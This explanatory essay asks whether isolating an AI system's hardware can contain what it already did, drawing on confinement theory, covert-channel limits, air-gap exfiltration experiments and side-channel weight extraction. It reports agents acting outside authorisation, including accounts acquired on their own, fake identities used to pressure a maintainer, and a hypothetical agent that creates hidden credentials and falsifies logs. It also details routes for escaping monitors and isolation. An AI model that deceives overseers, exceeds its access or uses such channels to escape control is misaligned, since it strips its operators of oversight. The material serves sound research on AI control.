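# Whether isolating an AI's hardware can contain actions it has already taken

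## What isolation cuts off and what it leaves in place

Isolation means cutting or restricting the physical or logical connections between a system and everything else. Security teams have long taken infected computers off the network first and worked out what happened afterwards. In the summer of 2026, after tests of AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had spilled over into other organisations' computers, politicians and researchers took up the same remedy for AI, usually calling it a "kill switch". *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

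Cutting a connection stops any later traffic through it but doesn't affect a file that left an hour earlier. Much of the disagreement about kill switches seems to come from people who consider one of these facts and neglect the other.

### Where an AI system runs

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, usually in a data centre. The strongest systems run across many computers at once, which is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) warns against picturing a single plug. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown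 University white paper on cutting the electricity to an AI system, concludes that many more places could run a given system than could have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can also take actions. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out (by running code or fetching a web page, for example), and the result goes back to the model as text, which it uses to write the next command. This loop can repeat thousands of times without a person reading any of it. Many of the services an agent uses belong to other companies and require a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission to enter. Most credentials work for anyone who presents them, from any machine.

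"The AI's hardware" therefore includes at least the accelerators that hold the weights and the machines on which the agent's commands take effect. An operator can isolate one and leave the other online. The risk with weights is that a particular file gets out, whereas an agent may cause harm through a command only a few words long.

### Forms of isolation

The lightest form of isolation in common use is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to confine a program or agent. Sandboxes are enforced mostly by software, so a flaw in that software, or a mistake in setting it up, can leave a way out. In addition to a sandbox, or instead of one, an operator can block all network traffic or allow only a short list of destinations. An operator can also revoke the agent's credentials, which leaves the physical connection in place but makes the service at the other end stop accepting the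 agent. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that does this. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

An air gap goes further by removing every network connection between a computer or network and the outside world. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure rely on air gaps for their most sensitive systems. People still carry files across them on portable drives. A running computer also gives off radio waves, heat and sound, which in principle can carry information, and some facilities put the machine in a shielded room whose metal lining keeps the radio waves in. The last measure, switching off the power, ends the computation, but the weights stay on the disks and will load again when the power returns.

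Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an out-of-control AI, in order of escalation: monitoring; voluntary disconnection from the network, together with the revoking of credentials; shutdown of the model by its developer; shutdown of the building by the data centre's operator; disconnection that the authorities force on network companies; and disconnection from the electrical grid, which they call the least precise and costliest. They give a reason why each might fail. Sometimes the site is not fully cut off, because people miss a network path or because backup generators keep it running, as they did at data centres in two recent events that severed the grid connection. Other reasons would apply however well the original data centre was isolated. The agent may hold accounts that no human knows about, copies of the model may already run on infrastructure the developer does not control,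 or the agent may have found computing power outside US jurisdiction.

### Two questions and a timeline

Anyone who isolates an AI system therefore needs to know whether the boundary will hold and what crossed it before it closed. Engineers can assess whether it will hold by examining and testing the barrier, but even certainty that it will hold wouldn't show what crossed earlier. Finding that out depends on what logs exist, who kept them and whether the system could tamper with them.

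Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for responding to an AI system outside anyone's control separates containment from threat neutralisation. Gruetzemacher also notes that very little existing work addresses what to do once control is lost. Ordinary incident response in computer security similarly distinguishes containing an intruder from removing what the intruder left behind.

Four points in time help to keep the questions separate:

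1. **First unauthorised action.** The system does something outside what its operators permitted.
2. **Detection.** A person or an automated monitor recognises that this has happened.
3. **Isolation.** Someone closes the boundary.
4. **Eradication.** Responders have found and removed whatever the system left outside.

If the barrier holds, everything that crosses it does so before the third point. Between the first and second points, nobody is trying to stop it, and this period can be long. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its automated monitoring in ten trials against 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, the monitor never caught 20 of them and reliably caught only eight. An attack that the monitor always misses goes undetected until somebody else notices it, perhaps the victim.

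People decide how quickly to isolate a system after detecting a problem. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule to shorten this delay. Responders must now pause a suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Elsewhere the delay may be much longer. Colgan and colleagues point out that a developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or that the people involved may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. The disruption caused by isolation is another reason to delay. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, argues in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that the more institutions build AI into their daily work, the more legitimate functions will stop along with the system being halted.

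How long eradication takes depends on whether responders know what to look for. Colgan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates further credentials for itself under the firm's own billing relationship, so no complete inventory of its access exists. It also gives the firm falsified logs. Once somebody identified the leased machines, a technician could isolate them in minutes, but without that inventory nobody could say with confidence when eradication was complete.

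### Five kinds of lasting effect

A lasting effect is a change outside the isolated system that remains after isolation. Five kinds matter here, and they differ in what it takes to remove them and how much they still depend on the system that caused them.

Copies of data or weights are the hardest to undo. Copying leaves the original in place, and no one can recall a copy from someone who wants to keep it. The harm from copying ordinary data is disclosure, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough accelerators can also run the same model, and the developer's off switch won't work on that copy.

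Credentials and accounts are easier to deal with, because the service that issued them can cancel them if somebody knows they exist. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a review by the Institute for Security and Technology of three incidents that summer, describes an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude that acquired accounts of its own. It needed an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and PyPI required an email address, so the agent found a free email provider and registered. Powering down the servers that ran Claude would have left both accounts open, though an account does nothing while nobody is using it.

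Code on other machines can keep running unattended. In the same case, a software package stayed available for roughly an hour, during which it ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection with the test. Self-copying code is harder to contain. Papernot gives the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm, a program that replicates from machine to machine. He told the news agency AFP that denying the AI its computing power would no longer be enough, and that responders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, "device by device by device".

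Isolation also leaves in place messages and files that other people or agents will act on. During cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and, according to IST, created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer recognized the deception and rejected the code. If the maintainer had been away that week, the messages would have stayed in the queue and been just as persuasive after the agent was switched off. Another agent could also read a note in a shared file and treat it as an instruction. These messages and files have no effect until a person or agent acts on them, so deleting them before then prevents the effect completely. Deleting them later does not undo actions already taken in response.

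The fifth kind is a change to later models through training. Developers train new models on large collections of text, which can include the output of earlier models. If that text includes output from a misbehaving system, it may alter a successor's weights, and taking the older system offline will not undo the change. The developer would have to find the material and train again without it, or discard the successor. IST's review contains no case of this, but it is listed here because the route exists and uses none of the connections that an emergency shutdown would cut.

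### The plug and the clock

*How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) compares the idea that a machine can always be unplugged to the oldest advice in tech support, to turn it off and on again. President Trump has expressed a similar idea, saying that we "always have something to stop them". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives a more careful version. He says that AI depends on things in the physical world, and that a local cut-off switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." But he adds that defenders have to know where the system is running, and that doing the same on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He believes local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

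Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, holds nearly the same view. According to RTL Today, he considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines.

Defenders of isolation can also try to avoid the delay of sending someone to the machine. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip, so that the chip stops unless a message from the authorities arrives each minute. In an emergency, the authorities could then stop the chip by withholding the message. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in 2024 for chips that need valid authorisation to run. It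 acknowledged that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones carried the mechanism.

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was already defending the view that unplugging a machine comes too late to prevent harm when the best learning programs played checkers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines act much faster than people at tasks within their range, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Having a way to stop the machine may not help by then, just as a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

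Wiener also argued that human control depends on feedback, because the power to change a machine's course is useless to someone who does not know that it needs changing. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. If a machine works faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The machine's speed matters only relative to that of whoever is watching, so even a slow machine can pose this problem. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to modern AI, arguing that if something becomes powerful fast enough, even people with the access and the capacity to turn it off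 cannot react in time.

Wiener's and Vermeer's claims are compatible, because Vermeer addresses whether the switch works and Wiener addresses whether anyone will use it soon enough. To show whether unplugging prevents harm, each claim needs an assumption about timing. Unplugging is enough if nothing that matters has left the hardware before isolation, or if whatever has left cannot function without the system, like an account that only the agent knew how to use. It is too late if the damaging step happens before isolation and its effect can continue without the system, as a running worm or a copied file can.

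Colgan and colleagues write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order. Their analysis covers only agents that could not do so that quickly, but they add that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

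## What theory says about confining a program

Computer scientists were asking whether a program could be confined long before there were AI agents to confine. In the early 1970s, many users shared one large computer, and a customer might want to run someone else's program on confidential data. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, asked how the customer could be sure that the program would not pass the data on.

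### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes two ways a program can injure a customer who gives it data. It can do its job badly, which produces wrong results that the customer can complain about, or it can leak the data to the program's owner, which usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted rules that would prevent any program from leaking, however its author had written it.

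He sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. The owner doesn't have to be present when the program writes the file and can collect it much later. Legitimate channels carry information as part of the service itself. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner must see and whose amount could encode something about the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A program that works the computer hard slows down everyone else's programs, for instance, and somebody can measure the slowdown. (Later authors usually count storage channels as covert too when they break the security policy.)

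The simplest rule that stops all of this is what Lampson called total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He judged it "quite impractical", because a program makes such calls whenever it asks the operating system for input, output or memory. His alternative let a confined program call other programs if those were either trusted or confined themselves. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the customer decides beforehand what goes into them. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, so the owner could learn nothing about the data from it. The owner could then accept or refuse the bill, as with a purchase order.

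But people cannot mask an output that they need. An output carries information only if it could have been different, and nobody has a reason to run a program whose answer they already know. Any output that people use is therefore a channel. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a dangerous AI answer only yes or no. This shrinks each answer to one bit, the smallest unit of information, but 64 answers could still carry a 64-bit encryption key to anyone who sees them and knows the code. A single bit can also matter a great deal, as when the AI falsely answers "yes" to the question of whether some software is safe to install.

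### Putting a limit on leaks

Lampson ended with a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit how fast the covert channels could carry information. The US Department of Defense took this approach in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, published in 1983 and adopted as a standard in 1985. The book graded operating systems for classified work. From grade B2 upwards, developers had to search for covert storage channels and estimate the maximum rate of each. Grade B3 extended the search to timing channels, in which the receiver learns something from how long an operation takes, and A1 required formal methods.

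The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains how developers should apply the book's thresholds. They should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and slow any that remain to 1 bit per second or less. The system should be able to record any use of channels above 0.1 bits per second, and developers may ignore slower ones. A channel above 100 bits per second seemed out of place in a secure computer because old terminals ran at roughly that speed.

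The Center conceded that the two lower figures were "not justified based on any specific policy", and gave two examples to show that no single limit suits every system. In the first, a computer processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each of about two million bits. A covert channel running at 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the speed of the old terminal, would take about 200 seconds to leak an image. It could leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the Center considered a negligible threat. In the second, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second, the bottom of the book's range, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

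Designers tolerated leaks because closing them reduces performance. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable penalty. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives an example from databases. A program handling unclassified data sends an update to a classified part of the system and needs a receipt to determine whether to resend it. The classified part can leak information by varying how long it delays the receipt. Removing receipts would close the leak, but the program could no longer confirm that its updates arrived. Moskowitz and Kang warned against ending up with "a secure brick" and concluded that designers could never fully remove covert channels from many practical systems.

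NIST's catalogue entry for the Orange Book, the 1985 standard, describes it as outdated and of historical interest only. Researchers still measure covert channels, including those between machines with no network connection to each other. *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) notes that signals such as sound, light and heat generally carry less data than ordinary radio links, but enough for text or cryptographic keys.

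### Capacity multiplied by time

The Center's two examples rest on the same calculation. If a channel has capacity C, in bits per second, and stays open for T seconds, the information that leaks through it is at most

leak ≤ C × T.

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, whatever code the sender and receiver agree on. The definition comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Let X be the signal that the sender puts in and Y what the receiver observes. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about X beforehand, and H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty left after seeing Y. The difference between them is the information that got through:

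I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The sender can change this amount by using some signals more often than others. Capacity is the largest amount that any such choice can achieve. It is measured in bits per use of the channel. If every use takes the same time, dividing capacity by that time gives bits per second.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected Shannon's definition to formal models of secure computers and used a toy machine to show that capacity can depend on people who are neither sending nor receiving. The machine displays 0 or 1, and any of three users can flip the display. The first user tries to signal to the second by flipping it or leaving it alone, while the third flips it for unrelated reasons. If the second user knows what the third has done, each look at the display can convey one full bit. If the second user knows nothing about the third's flips, and their total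 is as likely to be odd as even, the capacity is zero. A measured capacity therefore holds only under the conditions assumed in measuring it, including what the receiver knows.

Multiplying capacity by time can understate a leak, because capacity is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang constructed a channel in which the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero and the capacity is exactly zero, yet four bits get through perfectly in 15 ticks. They also describe a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, which again has zero capacity. Multiplying capacity by time is safe for channels that behave the same way throughout. For others, one has to count the different messages that the sender could get across within the period. If there are N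 of them, the leak is at most log₂ N bits.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed also judging a system by a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. The criterion matters when the secret is short. At one bit per second, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years, but leaking a 64-bit key would take about a minute.

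### Why no program can judge every other program

A limit on capacity applies to harmless and harmful programs alike. Two proofs show that no general procedure can examine each program first and restrain only the dangerous ones without error, though that would be more convenient.

The earlier proof is by Fred Cohen, who in the 1980s began the formal study of computer viruses, programs that spread by infecting other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction:

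1. Suppose there is a detector that takes any program, always finishes, and always decides correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program that contains the detector and applies it to the program itself.
3. If the verdict is "virus", the program does nothing. It infects nothing, so the verdict was wrong.
4. If the verdict is "not a virus", the program infects others, so the verdict was wrong again.

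The detector fails on this program either way, so no perfect detector can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied a similar argument to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They started from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The rest of the argument reduces the question of harm to the question of stopping:

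1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can decide, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any other program T, and build a new program that first runs T and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
4. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

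To apply this to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Predicting its behaviour would then be as hard as predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so they concluded that containment is "incomputable".

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. An air gap instead blocks harmless and harmful actions alike. The proof therefore doesn't show that no box can hold a superintelligence, although the result and the paper's title are popularly read that way. The proof even depends on isolation working, because running T in the second step must not by itself harm anyone. They justify this by saying that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". Their objection to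 complete isolation is that it may lose the benefits of having the AI.

Cohen (1987) found that virus detection is undecidable in general but listed a few kinds of systems that could be protected, including those with no sharing. He thought only systems with limited sharing were of practical interest, much as Lampson had thought total isolation sufficient but impractical.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes how much the theorem shows even about judging programs. It traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a property of every possible program. People can still prove things about a particular program, just as they can prove Pythagoras' theorem without a method for settling all mathematical statements.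 Engineers have verified, for example, that an entire operating system meets its specification. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because developers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER has the stronger argument about logic, but its remedy fits present-day agents poorly because many of them routinely write and run new code. CSER concedes that a program may be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

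The theorem still allows for a cautious checker that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. Such a checker will wrongly block some harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. Complete isolation is the extreme case, in which the operator refuses everything and does not need to judge the program. Cutting a cable reduces that cable's capacity to zero for every program on the machine, including one built to defeat all detectors. Isolation can still fail through a channel that nobody thought of, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. But engineers can inspect and measure a particular machine and its building to look for such channels, and undecidability has no bearing on that search.

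### Why isolation works only forwards

A boundary limits what crosses while it is in place. Suppose that a system goes online at time zero, its operator isolates it at time s, and somebody asks at a later time t how much could have leaked. With a steady capacity before isolation and another after it, the bound has two parts:

leak ≤ C(before) × s + C(after) × (t − s).

Isolation reduces the amount of information that leaks afterward, and perfect isolation reduces it to zero. It doesn't change the amount that had already left, which can be much larger. A network connection of one gigabit per second can carry as much in one second as a leak of one bit per second carries in almost 32 years.

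A connection that an operator cuts after an hour resembles Moskowitz and Kang's channel with 100 good bits followed by noise. Its long-run capacity is zero, but that figure does not measure how much data crossed during the hour. The National Computer Security Center called channels that carry a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist "transient". It noted that the usual capacity calculations do not normally apply to them and that they pose a real threat if the amount is large.

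The bound counts bits, but an agent may have opened an account or started a program on another machine with a very short message. A definition that Millen takes from Goguen and Meseguer covers these effects too. One user does not interfere with another if deleting all the first user's inputs from the history leaves everything the second user sees unchanged. If an operator isolates an AI system perfectly at time s, we can delete everything the system did after s and the outside world will look the same. Deleting what it did before s might remove a stolen file or a running worm from the outside world, so the guarantee does not cover actions before s.

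Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data and pass it to its owner the next time the owner called it. Similarly, an isolated machine that keeps its disks and later goes back online can release whatever it stored while isolated.

To extend the guarantee backwards in time, a defender needs a further premise, such as that the system has been isolated since it first ran, or at least since before it received the data in question. Then s is zero and the first part of the bound disappears. The operator must have isolated the system before there was any reason for suspicion, and must have made no exceptions since.

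The other possibility is a complete record of everything that crossed, kept where the system could not alter it. Responders could not use the record to retrieve what left, but they could use it to work out what to look for and where. Such a record is hard to make complete because a log covers only the channels its designers knew about. The National Computer Security Center warned that some timing channels are impractical to record, and that an operating system's logs may not distinguish a covert signal from ordinary activity. Even when a log shows a leak, it generally cannot show what leaked, since the sender may have encrypted it. The total volume still limits what could have left. If a reliable log shows that two megabytes left over the network, that traffic cannot have included a terabyte of weights, though it could easily have included a password or a worm.

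## Laboratory experiments on signals that cross an air gap

Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel in even a moderately complex computer. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light, heat and electrical wiring to get data off machines with no network connection, which supports his view. Much of the work comes from Mordechai Guri's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, but groups in China, South Korea, Germany and elsewhere have also run experiments, including the fastest so far.

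### A program inside and a receiver nearby

In nearly all the experiments, researchers run a program on the isolated computer that makes one of its components give off a signal, and they place a receiver within range. The program represents malicious software that an attacker has already brought in, which in practice might happen through an infected USB drive, a tampered delivery or an insider's help. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of the field, divides such an attack into getting into the network, collecting the data and getting the data out. The experiments test only the last of these stages.

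The receiver could be a second, internet-connected computer in the same room, a visitor's phone, or radio equipment on the other side of a wall. It has to be within range when the signal is sent, and the attacker has to be able to read what it picks up.

If the isolated system is an AI, the program inside could be the AI itself or code it wrote, so the first condition may already hold. The receiver is harder to supply because an AI that cannot communicate cannot recruit one. Somebody must have put it there before isolation or decide to help afterwards.

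### What crossed, how fast and how far

Heat is the slowest medium. *BitWhisper* (2015) describes one computer sending data to another beside it by warming it enough for the second computer's built-in temperature sensor to register the change. The method carried between one and eight bits an hour over 40 centimetres. Even at the higher rate, sending a 64-bit key would take eight hours, which is how long keys stayed in use in the National Computer Security Center's example.

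Sound can carry data faster. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent data between laptops by inaudible ultrasound, at 20 bits per second over almost 20 metres. High-security sites often remove speakers for this reason, but Guri's group then sent signals using the sounds of cooling fans, hard disks and power supplies. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) did the same with the sound a screen makes.

In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a smartwatch to receive ultrasound from computer speakers at up to 50 bits per second over more than six metres, although the wearer's body could block the signal. The errors followed no clear pattern. With a laptop's speakers at the highest rate, the watch lost everything at eight metres but received everything correctly at nine, which Guri thinks may be due to reflected sound. The error rates are all close to multiples of 1/24, so each may be based on a single message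 of about 24 bits.

Light needs a clear line of sight, and people in the room may notice it. CTRL-ALT-LED, which used the indicator lights on a keyboard, reached 3,330 bits per second over nine metres, according to a comparison of earlier experiments in *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026).

Magnetic fields are weak and fade quickly with distance, but slowly changing ones can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. In the 2019 ODINI experiment, Guri's group used the magnetic field around a processor to get data out of a computer inside such a cage, at 40 bits per second over about a metre.

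Computers can also send signals through electrical wiring. *PowerHammer* (2018) reports that a sensor on the power line could read signals in the current a computer draws, at 1,000 bits per second in one arrangement and 10 in another. In *SPECTER* (2026), Choi, Jung and Yoon instead had a computer send signals by controlling the power to its USB devices. A phone charging from the computer received up to 0.25 bits per second, and a person watching a mouse could read one bit per second. Many combinations failed. None of the five accessories they tried with the desktop computer gave a usable signal, and they tested a radio receiver only with its antenna touching the cable. Still, at 0.25 bits per second, a 64-bit key would get out in a little over four minutes.

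Radio transmission has improved the most. In 2014 AirHopper made a video cable act as a weak transmitter, whose signal a phone with an FM radio could receive at up to 480 bits per second. Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University later used other hardware. LANTENNA (2021) drew radio signals from an isolated network's cables, and COVID-bit reached a phone or laptop at least two metres away. Other groups achieved either high speed or long range. BitJabber sent 300,000 bits per second from a computer's memory over less than three metres, while EMLoRa reached up to 137 metres at no more than 14 bits per second.

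*TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary commercial LoRa equipment can receive signals from a video cable at distances of up to 87.5 metres, or at rates of up to 21,600 bits per second. LoRa is a long-range radio standard for sensors and other small devices. Many companies already operate LoRa receivers, so an attacker might use one whose owner knows nothing about the attack.

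Zhang and colleagues then reached 8.1 million bits per second at 20 metres, again from a video cable, with a program that needed no administrator rights. In a separate outdoor test, they recovered one complete packet of data at 208 metres. A 30-centimetre concrete wall reduced the share of bits received correctly only from 99.96% to 99.14%. None of 50 volunteers noticed any change on the screen.

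The most useful of these tests is probably the one that sent real files. A ten-megabyte file crossed ten metres without errors in 41.6 seconds, or about two million bits per second. At that rate a terabyte would take about 46 days, compared with 250,000 years at one bit per second. When a computer has a monitor attached, these channels therefore threaten more than passwords, keys and short texts, though for years it was reasonable to assume otherwise.

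The table gives the best reported figures. The rate and distance in a row often come from different tests, so an experiment may not have achieved both at once.

| Year | Medium and experiment | Best reported rate | Distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ultrasound (Hanspach and Goetz) | 20 bit/s | 19.7 m | Laptop microphone |
| 2014 | Radio from video cable (AirHopper) | 480 bit/s | 7–22 m | Phone with FM radio |
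| 2015 | Heat (*BitWhisper*) | 8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | Temperature sensor in another computer |
| 2018 | Power line (*PowerHammer*) | 1,000 bit/s | 2 m | Current sensor |
| 2019 | Magnetic field (ODINI) | 40 bit/s | 1 m | Magnetic sensor |
| 2019 | Light from keyboard (CTRL-ALT-LED) | 3,330 bit/s | 9 m | Camera or light sensor |
| 2020 | Radio from memory (BitJabber) | 300,000 bit/s | Under 3 m | Software-controlled radio |
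| 2021 | Radio from memory (EMLoRa) | 14 bit/s | 137 m | Software-controlled radio |
| 2025 | Ultrasound (Guri) | 50 bit/s | Over 6 m | Smartwatch |
| 2025 | Radio from video cable (Sun and colleagues) | 21,600 bit/s | 87.5 m | Commercial LoRa equipment |
| 2026 | USB power (Choi and colleagues) | 1 bit/s | Line of sight | Person or camera watching a mouse |
| 2026 | Radio from video cable (Zhang and colleagues) | 8,100,000 bit/s | 208 m | Radio equipment with directional antenna |

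Signals can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025), from Ruhr University Bochum, describes small computers, of the kind built into other equipment, that picked up radio signals from tens of metres away, at up to 100,000 bits per second, although they contained no radio. Here too, the attacker's code had to be running on the device already. An outsider could use an inbound channel to give new instructions to a program that its operators believe is cut off.

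### From the laboratory to a data centre

The experiments show that information can still flow after every network connection is removed, even with ordinary office equipment. Switching the machine off stops the flow, since all the channels in the table depend on a running computer.

Independent work supports the basic effects better than it supports the record speeds and distances. Several unconnected groups have drawn radio signals from video cables, starting with Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson at Cambridge in 1998, and several have sent data by ultrasound or from computer memory. But they mostly built new systems instead of repeating each other's experiments, so the evidence for the records comes from the groups that reported them.

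The comparison tables in these papers are not very useful because they repeat each study's own figures, sometimes incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues list 20 metres for DiskFiltration, which used hard-disk noise, but its inventors reported two. Zhang and colleagues also treat 87.5 metres as the previous radio record, although Sun and colleagues list two results above 130 metres, including one of their own that used a more flexible receiver. Choi and colleagues say that they did not measure error rates systematically and that other hardware may behave differently.

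It is less clear what these experiments mean for the data centres where large AI models run. Servers there usually have no monitor, speakers or mouse, which rules out the fastest channel in the table and several slow ones. They do have processors, memory, fans, power supplies and cables, but so do the thousands of machines around them, which all give off heat, noise and radio waves. In the closest test of such conditions, Zhang and colleagues switched on three more monitors within half a metre of the target. The share of correct bits fell only from 99.19% to 98.81%, but three monitors are a poor substitute for a hall full of accelerators. Cloud software can also prevent signalling, because a program in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) may have no access to the component it needs.

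The signals in the table also fade within a few hundred metres at most, so an attacker who wants to send data further needs a receiver that can pass it on over the internet. Signals from an isolated machine surrounded by empty, guarded ground would be much harder to pick up than signals from one beside a public road.

### What chips reveal about neural networks

In all these cases a program sends the signal deliberately. A system can also leak information unintentionally through its heat, power use, timing or radio emissions. This is called a side channel, and it doesn't require a malicious program. The fear for AI hardware is that somebody could record these leaks while a chip runs a model and work out the model's weights from them.

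Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, group the information recovered in such studies into three kinds: a network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights and its inputs. Several studies recovered only the architecture, some of them using software that shared a processor with the target. Others reconstructed images that a network was processing, and one extracted full models from specialised chips by measuring their power use. Recovering a whole large model is much harder than recovering an encryption key, because a key is short, while a network may have billions of weights, some of which leak more than others.

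Researchers with physical access to the chip have recovered real weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) obtained the parameters of image-recognition networks from Nvidia Jetson devices, which are small computers for equipment such as robots and cameras. They needed millions of recordings.

*Kraken*, a later study by an overlapping team (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), examined the units that modern chips use for most AI calculations. Using a probe at the chip and inputs they chose, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. This took an average of at most a few hundred thousand recordings.

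They also placed an antenna a metre away from a consumer graphics card, with glass between them, while the card ran a small version of the language model Llama with about a billion weights. They tried to recover three weights, assuming they already knew the seven neighbours of each. After two million recordings, their method ranked the correct value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the last, out of about 5,000 candidates each time. They conclude that weights do leak at this distance but that "exploiting it is not yet practical". They add that an attacker may not need every weight. Many companies adjust only a small part of a public model, so stealing that part would be enough.

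*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes an attack that extracts an entire model, but it works only if the attacker has already built a malicious circuit into the chip. The circuit hides the weights in the device's normal wireless traffic, so the attack would not work on a machine without such traffic. The choice of supplier matters more against this attack than anything an operator could do in an emergency.

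These results give little reason to fear that someone outside a data centre could read a large model's weights from the chips' emissions. They are more worrying for small devices that an attacker can take away and measure for as long as needed.

### Shielding, separation and their costs

Governments worried about such signals long before academics published on them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of emissions that unintentionally reveal what a device is processing. The National Security Agency used the name TEAPOT for emissions provoked deliberately. The subject became public in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that cheap equipment could read a computer screen from tens of metres away. Many of the official standards remain secret.

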